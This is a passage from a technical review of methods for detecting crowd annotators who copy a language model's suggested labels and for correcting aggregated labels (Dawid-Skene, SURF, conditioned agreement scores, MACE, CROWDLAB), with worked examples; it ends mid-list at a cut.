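Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, tested Dawid and Skene's method on simulated crowds in which up to 20% of workers passed off a language model's answers as their own. The crowds also included other kinds of cheater. The method separated cheaters from honest workers well when few workers used the language model, and much less well as that share grew. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, its AUC was 0.41 or lower in the worst tenth of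 trials, so in those trials it tended to rank cheaters above honest workers.

### Where the estimation starts

If *p* is known, the copy rate has only one best value. If the labels, confusion matrices and copy rates must all be estimated together, the likelihood can have several peaks, and the usual procedure converges to one near its starting point. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) recommends starting from a majority vote, because treating every label as equally likely at the start gives the procedure no direction in which to improve. But a majority vote has the drawback shown above when labels are copied.

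The starting copy rates also matter, because the resulting estimates tend to confirm them. Suppose five people who copy everything accept a suggestion and three careful annotators reject it. The model is 80% accurate and careful labels are 90% accurate. If the organiser starts by assuming that nobody copies and all eight are equally skilled, the suggestion has a 99.7% chance of being right, so accepting it gives no reason to suspect the copiers. If the organiser instead assumes that the five copy everything, their answers are ignored and the suggestion has a 0.5% chance of being right. Accepting it then becomes evidence that they copied.

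SURF starts each annotator's copy rate at the share of labels on which the annotator agrees with the model. The five copiers start at 100%, so SURF doesn't rely on their labels at the outset. But the starting value is too high for everyone else, since a careful annotator in the running example agrees with the model on 74% of items without copying any. If three such annotators label an item and two of them accept the suggestion, the suggestion has a 97% chance of being right. With their copy rates set to 74%, the calculated chance is only 42%, because the calculation discounts the two acceptances but not the rejection. This may be one reason why SURF did poorly with error-prone users and a good classifier, especially when copying was rare. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of the copy rate caused the poor results.

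Another way to start is to use the three-way patterns directly. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) divide annotators into three groups, estimate rough confusion matrices from the groups' joint answers, and then begin the usual updates. To decide which set of estimates belongs to which true label, they assume that the right label is more common in each group, on average, than any wrong one. To allow for copying, one would apply the method separately to items with the same suggestion, but the assumption fails there once annotators accept more than half of the wrong suggestions. A safer assumption is that annotators accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones, which holds at any copy rate below 100% as long as careful labels are better than chance.

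None of these starting points is reliable enough to use alone, so an organiser should run the estimation from several, including one that assumes no copying and one that assumes a lot, and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If very different copy rates have almost the same likelihood, more rounds of estimation will not show which is right, and the organiser needs some items with known answers.

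## Finding individual copiers by comparing annotators

An organiser who suspects copying often needs to know which annotators to investigate. Platforms already rank annotators by quality for similar reasons, but the usual scores measure how much an annotator's labels reveal about the true labels. An annotator who copies the model can score well, because the copied labels include whatever the model got right.

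### A score that is zero for guessers

Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answers don't depend on the true label. Suppose the task is to mark comments as toxic or harmless. If α is the share of toxic comments that an annotator marks as toxic, and β the share of harmless comments marked as harmless, the spammer score is

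S = (α + β − 1)²

An annotator who tosses a coin or always gives the same answer scores 0. A perfect annotator scores 1, and so does one who gets every answer backwards, because an organiser who notices this can reverse the labels.

An annotator who copies every label has the same α and β as the model. In the running example both are 0.8, so the copier's score is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. That is lower than the 0.64 of a careful annotator who is right 90% of the time, but higher than the 0.25 of one who is right 75% of the time. If the model were 95% accurate, the copier would score 0.81 and rank above both.

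Calculating these scores directly requires the true labels. When those are unknown, Raykar and Yu estimate α and β by a procedure like Dawid and Skene's that starts from a majority vote. If many of the votes are copied labels, this makes the copiers look even better. Raykar and Yu suggest using the score to award bonuses and drop spammers, but if the model's suggestions are good, some of the bonuses would go to annotators who copied them.

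### Agreement with other annotators

Another common score is how often an annotator agrees with colleagues. Two full copiers in the running example agree on every item, two careful annotators agree on 82%, and a copier and a careful annotator agree on 74%. If a share *f* of the colleagues copy everything, then

- a copier agrees with the average colleague on 74% + 26% × *f* of items,
- a careful annotator agrees with the average colleague on 82% − 8% × *f*.

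Copiers get the higher score once about 24% of their colleagues copy.

Copiers can do well even when compared with people who never copy. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models, three doctoral students and a group of crowd workers classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less. A crowd worker who pasted in a recent model's answers would probably have agreed with the students more often than a typical honest worker did.

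Correlated agreement is a score that corrects for agreement by chance. It comes from research on rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. The score is the share of items on which two annotators agree, minus how often one annotator's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which only 5% of comments are toxic. Two people who always answer "not toxic" agree on every comment, but their answers also match across different comments, so they score zero. The correction doesn't help against copying. In the running example, answers to different items match half the time, so two full copiers score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while two careful annotators score only 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

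### What shared mistakes reveal

Combining data from websites raises a similar problem, because sites copy facts from one another. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed a method that detects this copying while working out which facts are true. It treats shared false values as much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues compare the method to how teachers decide whether pupils copied from each other in a multiple-choice quiz. They also explain that overall similarity is a poor guide, because two accurate sources resemble each other without copying, and a source that copies only part of its data may not look much like the original. Where there is no true answer, as with film ratings, similar answers may just reflect similar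 tastes.

The New Jersey match mentioned earlier is one step in a longer calculation in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, an invented example in which websites list the capitals of five US states. Two of the sites, each right only 20% of the time, give the same answer for four states. The calculation assumes that a copier copies 80% of its values:

| State | One site | The other site | Odds of copying multiplied by |
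|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Atlantic (wrong) | Atlantic (wrong) | 49 |
| New York | New York (wrong) | New York (wrong) | 47 |
| Florida | Miami (wrong) | Miami (wrong) | 46 |
| Arizona | Phoenix (right) | Phoenix (right) | 5 |
| Texas | Houston (wrong) | Arlington (wrong) | 0.2 |

Together these factors multiply the odds that one site copied the other by about 107,000. A 20% chance of copying, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of about 27,000 to 1, and the probability that the sites are independent falls from 0.80 to 0.00004. For two accurate sites that share four right answers, that probability falls only from 0.80 to 0.79. In the table, agreeing on Phoenix raises the odds of copying even though it is a right answer, because two sites this inaccurate would seldom both be right by chance.

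*Data Fusion* reports a test on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for computer science books. Choosing the most common list gave the correct authors for 71% of a sample of 100 books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. The program flagged 508 of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common as probably dependent. The researchers checked the author lists but not whether the shops had copied, so the test gives little evidence of how many of the 508 pairs involved copying.

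*Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) applies the idea to crowd workers who copy from one another. The idea works less well for tasks with few possible labels. For two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by about 400 if there are 50 possible wrong answers, but only by about 8 if there is one. Annotators who copy a model's suggestions make the same mistakes because they share a source, not because they copy from each other, and the organiser has a record of those suggestions.

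### Comparing people within groups of suggestions

The score that Zhang and colleagues propose uses that file and needs no true labels. They designed it for crowd workers who secretly get their answers from a chatbot. (The paper was published as *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.) The organiser can't see the chatbot's answers, so they approximate them by running a model on the same questions. In model-assisted annotation, the organiser knows exactly which label each person saw and doesn't need to approximate it.

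This method compares annotators only on items that the model labeled the same way. Among comments the model called toxic, the suggestion is always the same, so it can't explain why two annotators both reject it for some comments and not others. If they tend to reject it for the same comments, they must be responding to the comments themselves.

The calculation for one annotator goes as follows:

1. Sort the items into groups by the model's label.
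2. Take an item from one group and a random colleague who also labelled it. Add a point if their answers agree.
3. Take another item from the same group that the colleague labelled. Subtract a point if the annotator's answer to the original item agrees with the colleague's answer to this one.
4. Repeat for the annotator's other items, average the results within each group, and weight each group by its share of all items.

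When there are only two possible labels, two answers agree if they are the same. When there are more, two answers agree if that pair of labels appears on the same item more often than expected by chance, so "slightly better" and "clearly better" might count as agreement.

In the running example, suppose the model labels 500 of the 1,000 comments toxic and is right about 400 of them. Two careful annotators give the same answer on 82% of the 500. Each accepts 74% of the suggestions, so their answers to different comments match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205. Two annotators who each copy half the time agree about as often, on 82.5% of the comments. But each accepts 87% of the suggestions, so their answers to different comments match 77.4% of the time and their score is only 0.051. Two full copiers accept every suggestion, so their answers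 always match, whether on the same comment or on different ones, and their score is zero.

The score falls to a quarter because copying never produces a rejection. Let *r*i be the probability that annotator *i*'s careful label rejects the suggestion, and *r*ij the probability that the careful labels of *i* and *j* both reject it on the same item. With copying, *i* rejects with probability (1 − εi)*r*i, and both reject with probability (1 − εi)(1 − εj)*r*ij. The covariance of their rejections is therefore

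(1 − εi)(1 − εj)*r*ij − (1 − εi)*r*i × (1 − εj)*r*j = (1 − εi)(1 − εj) × (*r*ij − *r*i*r*j)

The last bracket is the covariance for careful labels. In the example, it is 0.17 − 0.26² = 0.102. If both annotators copy half the time, the covariance between their labels shrinks to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.102 = 0.026. With two labels, the score is twice the covariance.

The derivation assumes that when one annotator copies an item, the other is no more likely to copy it. This assumption can fail if everyone labels the items in the same order and gets tired towards the end. If both annotators copied the same half of the items, the covariance would be 0.068 instead of 0.026, and much of the copying would be hidden. Showing each person the items in a different random order prevents this.

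### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on two sets of real labels. In one, crowd workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. Five people labelled each comment, and each person labelled 73 on average. In the other, people compared two chatbot answers to the same prompt and rated on a five-point scale which was better. This second set has 10,461 comparisons with four ratings each.

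Nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters of three kinds:

- Model cheaters gave a language model's answer to every question.
- Random cheaters drew their answers at random, in the same proportions as the labels in the data.
- Biased cheaters gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed otherwise.

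Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the workers. The organiser's labels came from a separate run of the model that the cheaters used.

The competing scores were plain agreement, correlated agreement, and the reliability that Dawid and Skene's method assigns to each worker. A fourth score counted agreements only when both workers differed from the organiser's model. This score penalises copiers heavily but guessers only lightly. In the running example, a random guesser and a careful annotator reject the suggestion together on 13% of items, not far below the 17% for two careful annotators.

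The researchers measured success by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. When the model cheaters used GPT-4, the average results were:

| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement against the model | Dawid and Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
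| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The conditioned score was only slightly better than correlated agreement on the comments, but much better on the preference ratings, especially for unfavourable mixes of cheaters. Its 10th-percentile AUC across the preference-rating trials was 0.77, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the other scores.

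The preference result depended on the cheaters using GPT-4. When they used one of four other models, Dawid and Skene's method did as well as the conditioned score or better, for example 0.97 against 0.93 with Microsoft's small Phi model. The conditioned score came first or tied for first in 15 of the 20 combinations of task and model. Its lowest average was 0.78, while every other score fell to 0.68 or below at least once. An organiser who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect therefore has good reason to prefer the conditioned score.

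The simulation figures are hard to apply to ordinary copying for two reasons. Each AUC covers all three kinds of cheater together, so 0.85 doesn't show how well the score picks out people who copied the model. The simulated model cheaters also copied every label, and someone who copies only half the time looks more like an honest worker and is harder to find.

### Which assumptions held

Zhang and colleagues proved that honest work earns the best score under certain assumptions, then checked those assumptions on their data. The strictest version requires that, given the organiser's model label, a cheater's label provides almost no further information about the truth or about other cheaters' labels. This did not hold, because the labels from two runs of the same chatbot had more in common than a third run could account for, and this remaining overlap was often larger when the organiser used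 a different model from the cheaters.

A weaker assumption is enough against people who judge some items and copy or guess the rest, as in the mixture model. Within groups, two honest people's labels must be more closely related than those of an honest person and a model, or those of two model runs. This generally held when the organiser used the same model as the cheaters. The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference ratings, where two GPT-4 runs were more closely related than two people (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' measure).

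That is the same combination that gave the 0.85. The score probably still worked because at most a fifth of the workers used GPT-4, so the simulated cheaters were mostly compared with other kinds of worker. If most of the crowd copied GPT-4, the score might favour the copiers.

Logging the suggestions removes this problem. Someone who copies the label on the screen returns the label that defines the group, so copying creates no further agreement between two copiers within that group. The organiser should therefore store the suggestion each person saw rather than rerun the model later, when its output may differ.

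### Where the score goes wrong

A low score can mean several things. These are the results for different annotators in the running example, each compared with a careful colleague who is right 90% of the time:

| Annotator | Spammer score | Conditioned score | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies, 90% accurate | 0.64 | 0.205 | 74% |
| Never copies, 70% accurate | 0.16 | 0.102 | 62% |
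| Copies half, otherwise 90% accurate | 0.49 | 0.102 | 87% |
| Copies everything | 0.36 | 0 | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The conditioned score depends on the product (1 − ε)(2*c* − 1), where *c* is the accuracy of careful labels. An annotator who copies half the time and is otherwise 90% accurate therefore gets the same score as one who never copies and is 70% accurate. The acceptance rate helps to tell them apart. Copiers accept more suggestions than careful annotators and guessers accept fewer, so a low score with a high acceptance rate points to copying.

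*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes "becomes ineffective" when the copied source is good. The conditioned score has the same weakness, because when the model is seldom wrong, honest annotators have few wrong suggestions to reject in common. With an 80% accurate model, two careful annotators need about 20 shared items before their score is two standard errors above zero. They need about 130 with a 95% accurate model and about 1,300 with a 99% accurate one. On smaller jobs, honest annotators score about as low as copiers.

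An annotator may ignore the suggestion and copy from another model instead. Suppose two people copy everything from a different model that is also 80% accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. They agree on every item, and their score of 0.435 is more than double that of two careful annotators. This is an extreme case, since different models often make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each model that people might be using and keeping the lowest result. They tested this on cheaters who chose between two models, and it remained the most robust method. It can only help if the organiser includes the model that the annotators used.

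Honest annotators who misread an instruction in the same way reject the same correct suggestions, which raises their scores, while an annotator who read it properly scores lower. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related problem: if models become much better than people, the agreement that remains among people after accounting for the model's answers may no longer reflect the truth.

The models in their experiments, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and Nakamura and colleagues found that newer ones agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The score can still separate copiers from careful annotators. If the model in the running example were 90% accurate, it would agree with a careful annotator on 82% of items, as often as two careful annotators agree with each other. A careful annotator's score would fall from 0.205 to 0.115, still well above a copier's score of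 zero.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models and people tend to disagree on the same texts, which they attribute to ambiguity. Even then, honest annotators can share some rejections. Suppose four fifths of the items are obvious and the rest are a coin toss for everyone, including the model. Two honest people would reject suggestions only on the ambiguous items and score 0.08. The score would show that they had read the items, though nobody could say whose answers were right.

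### What a low score justifies

In the simulations, some real workers scored below the cheaters' average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these workers may also have cheated or been given unusually difficult items. On subjective tasks, a worker with uncommon but sincere opinions would also tend to score low.

Even a detector with a good AUC can flag many honest workers when copiers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 workers copy, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.85. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the copiers would also flag about 24 honest workers, so about three quarters of those flagged would be honest.

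Scores are also less certain for annotators who have labelled few items. An honest annotator from the running example who labelled 73 items, each compared with one careful colleague, would usually score between about 0.10 and 0.31. Someone who copied half of them would usually score between 0.01 and 0.19. To account for this uncertainty, Raykar and Yu recalculate each annotator's score on 100 random resamples of the data and rank people by the lower end of the resulting range. This suits an organiser choosing whom to reward, because it tends to rank people lower if they have labelled only a few items. An organiser looking for copiers should instead use the upper end and follow up only people whose upper end is low.

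A low score and a high acceptance rate are a reason to give an annotator some known-answer items or altered suggestions, which can confirm that they are copying. Withholding pay or dismissing someone on the score alone would be unfair. Researchers who collect free-text answers face the same difficulty. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed them and found that the signs they used to spot model-written answers were often subjective or impossible to verify. The paper describes openness about AI use as the clearest basis for action, and 9 of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers said that workers had told them voluntarily. An organiser can encourage this by asking annotators how they used the suggestions and promising not to dock their pay for an honest answer.

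## Correcting the labels once copying is allowed for

Dawid and Skene's method is the usual starting point for combining annotators' labels into a dataset because it gives more weight to reliable annotators. Copying makes the method overconfident in the model's suggestions, but a small change to its formulas corrects this.

### Dawid and Skene's method step by step

The loop outlined earlier needs only a record of who gave which answer to which item. In full, it runs as follows:

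1. Give each item a starting probability for every possible label, such as the share of votes that the label received.
2. Average these probabilities over all items to estimate how common each label is.
3. Estimate a confusion matrix for each source. Its entry π(*l*, *m*) is the sum of the probabilities of *l* over the items that the source labelled *m*, divided by the sum of the probabilities of *l* over all items that the source labelled.
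4. For each item, multiply the frequency of each label by the matrix entries for the answers given, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the new label posteriors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses fractional counts. For example, if a message is 90% likely to be spam and an annotator marked it as legitimate, that label counts as 0.9 of a missed spam message and 0.1 of a correct answer.

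Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation maximisation. Dawid and Skene described it as a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the observed answers most probable. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues add in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) that it may reach only a local peak in that probability.

When annotators err independently, Dawid and Skene's method can be more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversarial and wrong more often than right. With three answers per item, majority voting was right on 81% of items and Dawid and Skene's method on 88%. With seven answers, the figures were 91% and 97%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the method's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

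The method can go wrong when an annotator has seen few items with a particular label. If someone labelled five spam messages and apparently got them all right, their estimated chance of missing spam is zero. A single answer of "legitimate" from them then rules out spam, whatever everyone else answered. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the standard procedure often produces such probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. By default, their software adds the equivalent of eight imaginary answers per true label, 60% of them right. The annotator with five right answers would then have 9.8 right answers out of 13, or 75%.

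Items with known answers can also make the estimates more stable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the answers of two language models, and set the starting confusion matrices from 400 human-labelled items. An organiser who suspects copying could use known-answer items to set both the starting confusion matrices and the starting copy rates.

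### One item with three answers

Suppose the model in the running example labels an item A, and three annotators who saw this suggestion answer A, A and B. The model is right 80% of the time and careful labels are right 90% of the time. If all four answers were independent, the two possible labels would compare as follows:

- A: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0648
- B: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018

A would have a probability of 97%. But annotators who copy half the time keep 95% of right suggestions and 55% of wrong ones, so the products become

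- A: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0361
- B: 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.0272

and the probability of A falls to 57%. At a copy rate of 80% it is 39%, so B becomes the better label even though the model and two of the three annotators chose A.

The correction weakens only the answers that match the suggestion. Copying never produces a rejection, so a rejection is as informative from a frequent copier as from anyone else:

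| Copy rate | Keeping the suggestion multiplies the odds that it is right by | Rejecting it divides them by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 9 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 9 |

A single reliability weight per annotator isn't enough. Giving a frequent copier a low weight would also discount their corrections to the model's suggestions, which are the most useful labels they provide.

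Knowing each annotator's overall accuracy doesn't help either. At a copy rate of 80%, the annotators are right on 82% of items. If we use that figure and assume independence, A gets a probability of 95% instead of 39%. This is a simple case of the problem that *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* demonstrates with language models.

In practice, Dawid and Skene's method has to estimate the accuracies too, which makes matters worse. Suppose three annotators with a copy rate of 50% label a very large number of items, and the organiser includes the model as a fourth source. Starting from the annotators' majority vote, the estimates settle at about 96% accuracy for the model and 89% for the annotators. The resulting posteriors are far too favourable to the suggestion:

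| Annotators who keep the suggestion | Items per 1,000 | Suggestion actually right | Dawid and Skene's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 719 | 95% | Over 99% |
| Two | 190 | 57% | Over 99% |
| One | 73 | 8% | 77% |
| None | 18 | Under 1% | 5% |

When two of the three annotators reject the suggested label, the method keeps it anyway, which is nearly always a mistake. Its labels are 82% accurate, compared with 88% for a plain majority vote.

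With the right copy rate, the corrected posteriors match the "actually right" column. They give the same labels as the majority vote here, so accuracy stays at 88%, but the organiser now knows that the majority label is about as likely to be wrong as right on the 190 items that split two to one. At a copy rate of 80%, the correction changes labels and raises accuracy from 82% to 84%. Most of the remaining errors are items on which all three annotators kept a wrong suggestion, and reweighting their answers cannot reveal these errors.

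### How SURF changes the method

Lockhart and colleagues' SURF builds this correction into Dawid and Skene's loop. It treats the model as another source, with its own confusion matrix and a copy rate of zero, so it can learn that the model is poor or confuses two particular labels. When an annotator's answer matches the suggestion, SURF replaces the matrix entry π with ε + (1 − ε)π, where ε is the annotator's copy rate. After each update of the label posteriors, it re-estimates every annotator's ε using the shortcut that treats careful annotators as faultless, which introduces the biases described earlier.

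For an answer that differs from the suggestion, the paper's published equations use π where the mixture model requires (1 − ε)π. With a copy rate of 50% and a wrong suggestion, the probabilities of the two possible answers then sum to 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the label posterior, because the missing factor is the same whichever label is true and cancels when the results are rescaled. In the worked item, the probability of A is still 57%.

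The factor does matter when comparing likelihoods across estimation runs from different starting points. Without it, a high copy rate doesn't lower the likelihood of rejections, so the comparison would favour solutions that overestimate copying. The paper's separate formula for estimating ε does include the factor.

Another slip could affect the labels themselves. The paper defines the confusion matrix with the true label first and the answer second, but its formula for estimating the matrix reverses the order. If a programmer implements both as printed, an annotator who misses 30% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail would appear to miss 5% and wrongly flag 30%. The running example would not reveal the mistake, because both kinds of error are equally common there.

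A larger problem is that SURF still counts copied labels when it estimates the confusion matrix. The matrix therefore contains the annotator's accuracy over copied and careful labels together, 85%, instead of the 90% for careful labels alone. SURF then applies the copy rate as well, so it allows for copying but still treats the copies as evidence of skill. In the worked item, the probability of A would be 65% instead of 57%. At a copy rate of 80%, it would be 54% instead of 39%, and SURF would choose the wrong label.

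### A fuller update

The remedy is the weighting introduced earlier for estimating copy rates, in which each answer counts in proportion to the probability that it was careful. When the true label is uncertain, the organiser has to calculate that probability for each possible label. For an answer that matches the suggestion *m*, when the true label is *l*, Bayes' rule gives

*g*(*l*) = (1 − ε) π(*l*, *m*) / (ε + (1 − ε) π(*l*, *m*))

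For any other answer *g* is 1, because a copier would have returned the suggestion. Writing *T*(*l*) for an item's current posterior probability of label *l*, the updates for one annotator are

- new π(*l*, *m*) = (sum of *T*(*l*) × *g*(*l*) over the items the annotator labelled *m*) / (sum of *T*(*l*) × *g*(*l*) over all the annotator's items)
- new ε = average, over the annotator's items, of the sum over labels of *T*(*l*) × (1 − *g*(*l*))

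Dawid and Skene's method counts each answer fractionally, splitting it between the possible true labels. The fuller update also splits it between copying and judging.

In the running example with known true labels, this gives the same 500 copies as before. Of the 500 careful answers that remain, 360 + 90 = 450 are right, which gives the correct accuracy of 90%. If the organiser starts instead from the mixed accuracy of 85%, one round raises the estimate to 89%.

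MACE, the method mentioned earlier for scoring annotators' reliability, offers a precedent. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) gave every answer a hidden marker for whether the annotator was "spamming" on that item, and estimated the markers together with the true labels. A spammer draws answers from a personal distribution that is the same for every item, such as always choosing the first option. A copier's answers follow the suggestion, which changes from item to item and is usually right, so MACE would tend to rate a copier as competent. The fuller update replaces the fixed distribution with the suggestion on the screen and drops MACE's assumption that anyone who tries gets the answer right.

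Hovy and colleagues ran their estimation from 100 random starting points and kept the result with the highest likelihood. The fuller update needs the same precaution.

### Tests on simulated users

Lockhart and colleagues tested SURF in the handwritten-digit simulation mentioned earlier. Each run used 1,000 digits, and 5, 10 or all 15 simulated users labeled each one. The model and the careful answers were each wrong 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and copy rates rose from zero in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers repeated every combination ten times.

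These are the average accuracies for two settings. In the first, the model is wrong on half of the digits, careful answers are wrong on a quarter, and each digit has five answers. In the second, the model is wrong on a quarter, careful answers are wrong on three quarters, and each digit has 15 answers.

| Copy rate | Poor model, good users: SURF | Dawid and Skene | Majority vote | Good model, poor users: SURF | Dawid and Skene |
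|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 58% | 100% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 92% | 62% | 100% |
| 20% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 76% | 83% | 94% |
| 40% | 97% | 67% | 69% | 90% | 77% |

When the model is poor and the users are good, copying hardly reduces SURF's performance. Dawid and Skene's method also performs well at low copy rates, but its performance drops sharply at higher rates and ends slightly below that of a majority vote.

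With a good model and poor users, SURF did worst when nobody copied. At copy rates of up to 20%, its labels were less accurate than the model's own, which were right on 75% of the digits, so an organiser would have done better to keep every suggestion. More data made SURF less accurate. With no copying, it got every digit right when it had five answers per digit instead of 15. Accuracy also varied widely between runs, by about 22 percentage points either way at a copy rate of 20%, perhaps because some runs found the right solution and others settled on a wrong one.

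When both the model and the users were wrong three quarters of the time, SURF's accuracy depended heavily on the number of answers per digit. At a copy rate of 50%, it was 31% with five answers, 77% with ten and 95% with 15.

The users and the model in these tests were both simulated. The users copied at random with a fixed probability and otherwise judged independently, exactly as SURF assumes. The tests therefore show that SURF can often recover the labels when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of real annotators. All the users in a pool also had the same copy rate and error rate, so the tests don't show how well SURF handles the mixture of diligent and careless users that most organisers face.

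The simulated errors may also have been unusually easy to correct, because real annotators' mistakes are less regular. Lockhart and colleagues call the users' confusion matrices "pairwise flippers", which suggests that each user mistook a given digit for one particular other digit. An algorithm can learn this pattern and use even wrong answers to infer the right digit. This would explain how Dawid and Skene's method could label every digit correctly when users were wrong three quarters of the time.

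### Dropping, discounting or relabelling

An organiser who has identified frequent copiers can drop their labels, keep the labels but give less weight to their agreement with the model, or pay for new ones. To compare these options, suppose five annotators label every item in the running example. Two never copy, three copy 80% of the time, and all five are equally skilled when they judge an item themselves. The organiser knows these rates.

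| Treatment | New labels per 1,000 items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all five | 0 | 87.5% |
| Drop the three copiers, and let the model break ties | 0 | 95.4% |
| Keep all five and discount agreement | 0 | 96.2% |
| Discount, and get one more label where the two careful annotators disagree | 180 | 97.2% |
| Replace all the copiers' labels | 3,000 | 99.1% |

The new labels come from careful annotators who don't see the suggestion.

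Dropping the copiers achieves most of the improvement that is possible without new labels. Discounting their labels improves accuracy a little more because it keeps the copiers' corrections. It also works fairly well even if the estimated copy rate is wrong. If the organiser thought that the three copied 50% of the time instead of 80%, accuracy would be 95.7%, still slightly higher than if they were dropped. Dropping makes more sense for someone who copies everything, since that person's labels add no information to the suggestion.

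The comparison assumes that the organiser drops the right people. Real filters are much less reliable, especially on subjective tasks. *Balancing Quality and Variation* tested several on two datasets in which earlier checks had already identified the spammers. One contained ratings of harmful language by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the ratings, two filters beat that baseline, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and removing the lowest 2 to 4% worked best. Removing more than about 5% tended to push the average labels away from those of the honest annotators, because the filters often removed people with minority opinions.

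Copying increases this danger because, when most annotators keep the model's wrong suggestions, the one who disagrees most may be the one correcting them. Hovy and colleagues add that removing the person with the lowest agreement always raises agreement among the rest, whatever the quality of their work, so the process has no natural stopping point.

Researchers disagree about what to do with free-text answers they suspect crowdworkers wrote with a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 57% of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers excluded them, 27% kept them but flagged them, and 25% set them aside for separate analysis, with some doing more than one of these. Another 14% included them without special treatment. For suggested labels, flagging is a sensible minimum, because it lets someone reverse the decision later if the estimated copy rate turns out to be wrong.

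Relabelling is the only one of the three remedies that adds new information, and corrected posteriors help identify which items to relabel. In the team of three annotators who each copy half the time, the 190 items on which they split two to one in favour of the suggestion contain 82 of the 121 wrong labels. Relabelling each of these items once, carefully and without a suggestion, would reduce the 82 errors to 19 and raise overall accuracy from 88% to 94%. A random selection of 190 items would include only about 23 of the errors. An organiser who relied on Dawid and Skene's uncorrected estimates would not send the 190 split items for relabelling, because their labels would look more than 99% certain.

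If there is no money for new labels, the organiser can leave out the least certain items. Hovy and colleagues found that omitting the 10% of items with the least certain MACE labels raised accuracy from 93% to 95% on one language task and from 94% to 97% on another. With copied labels, this works only if the posteriors allow for copying. Omitting items can also leave a dataset with too few hard ones.

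The posterior probabilities are worth keeping after the organiser has chosen a label for each item, because the organiser can use them to estimate the model's accuracy. For the same team of three, scoring the model against the chosen labels would still give the inflated 91%. Averaging the probabilities that its suggestions are right gives the true figure, 80%, because a suggestion with a 57% chance of being right counts as 0.57 of a right answer instead of a whole one. If the estimated copy rate is too low, this average will also be too high.

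### Adding a classifier to the vote

The methods so far don't use an item's content. A classifier can, which helps when an item has only one or two human labels but resembles others that have more. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) includes a classifier's predictions in a weighted average that needs no repeated updates.

CROWDLAB starts from majority labels and trains a classifier on them. For each item it uses a prediction from a version of the classifier that did not train on that item. It also turns each annotator's answer into a prediction. If annotators match the majority 90% of the time on average, the chosen label gets a probability of 0.9 and the others share the remaining 0.1. The final probabilities are a weighted average of all these predictions, with weights

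- for an annotator: 1 − (disagreement with other annotators) / (error rate of always guessing the most common label)
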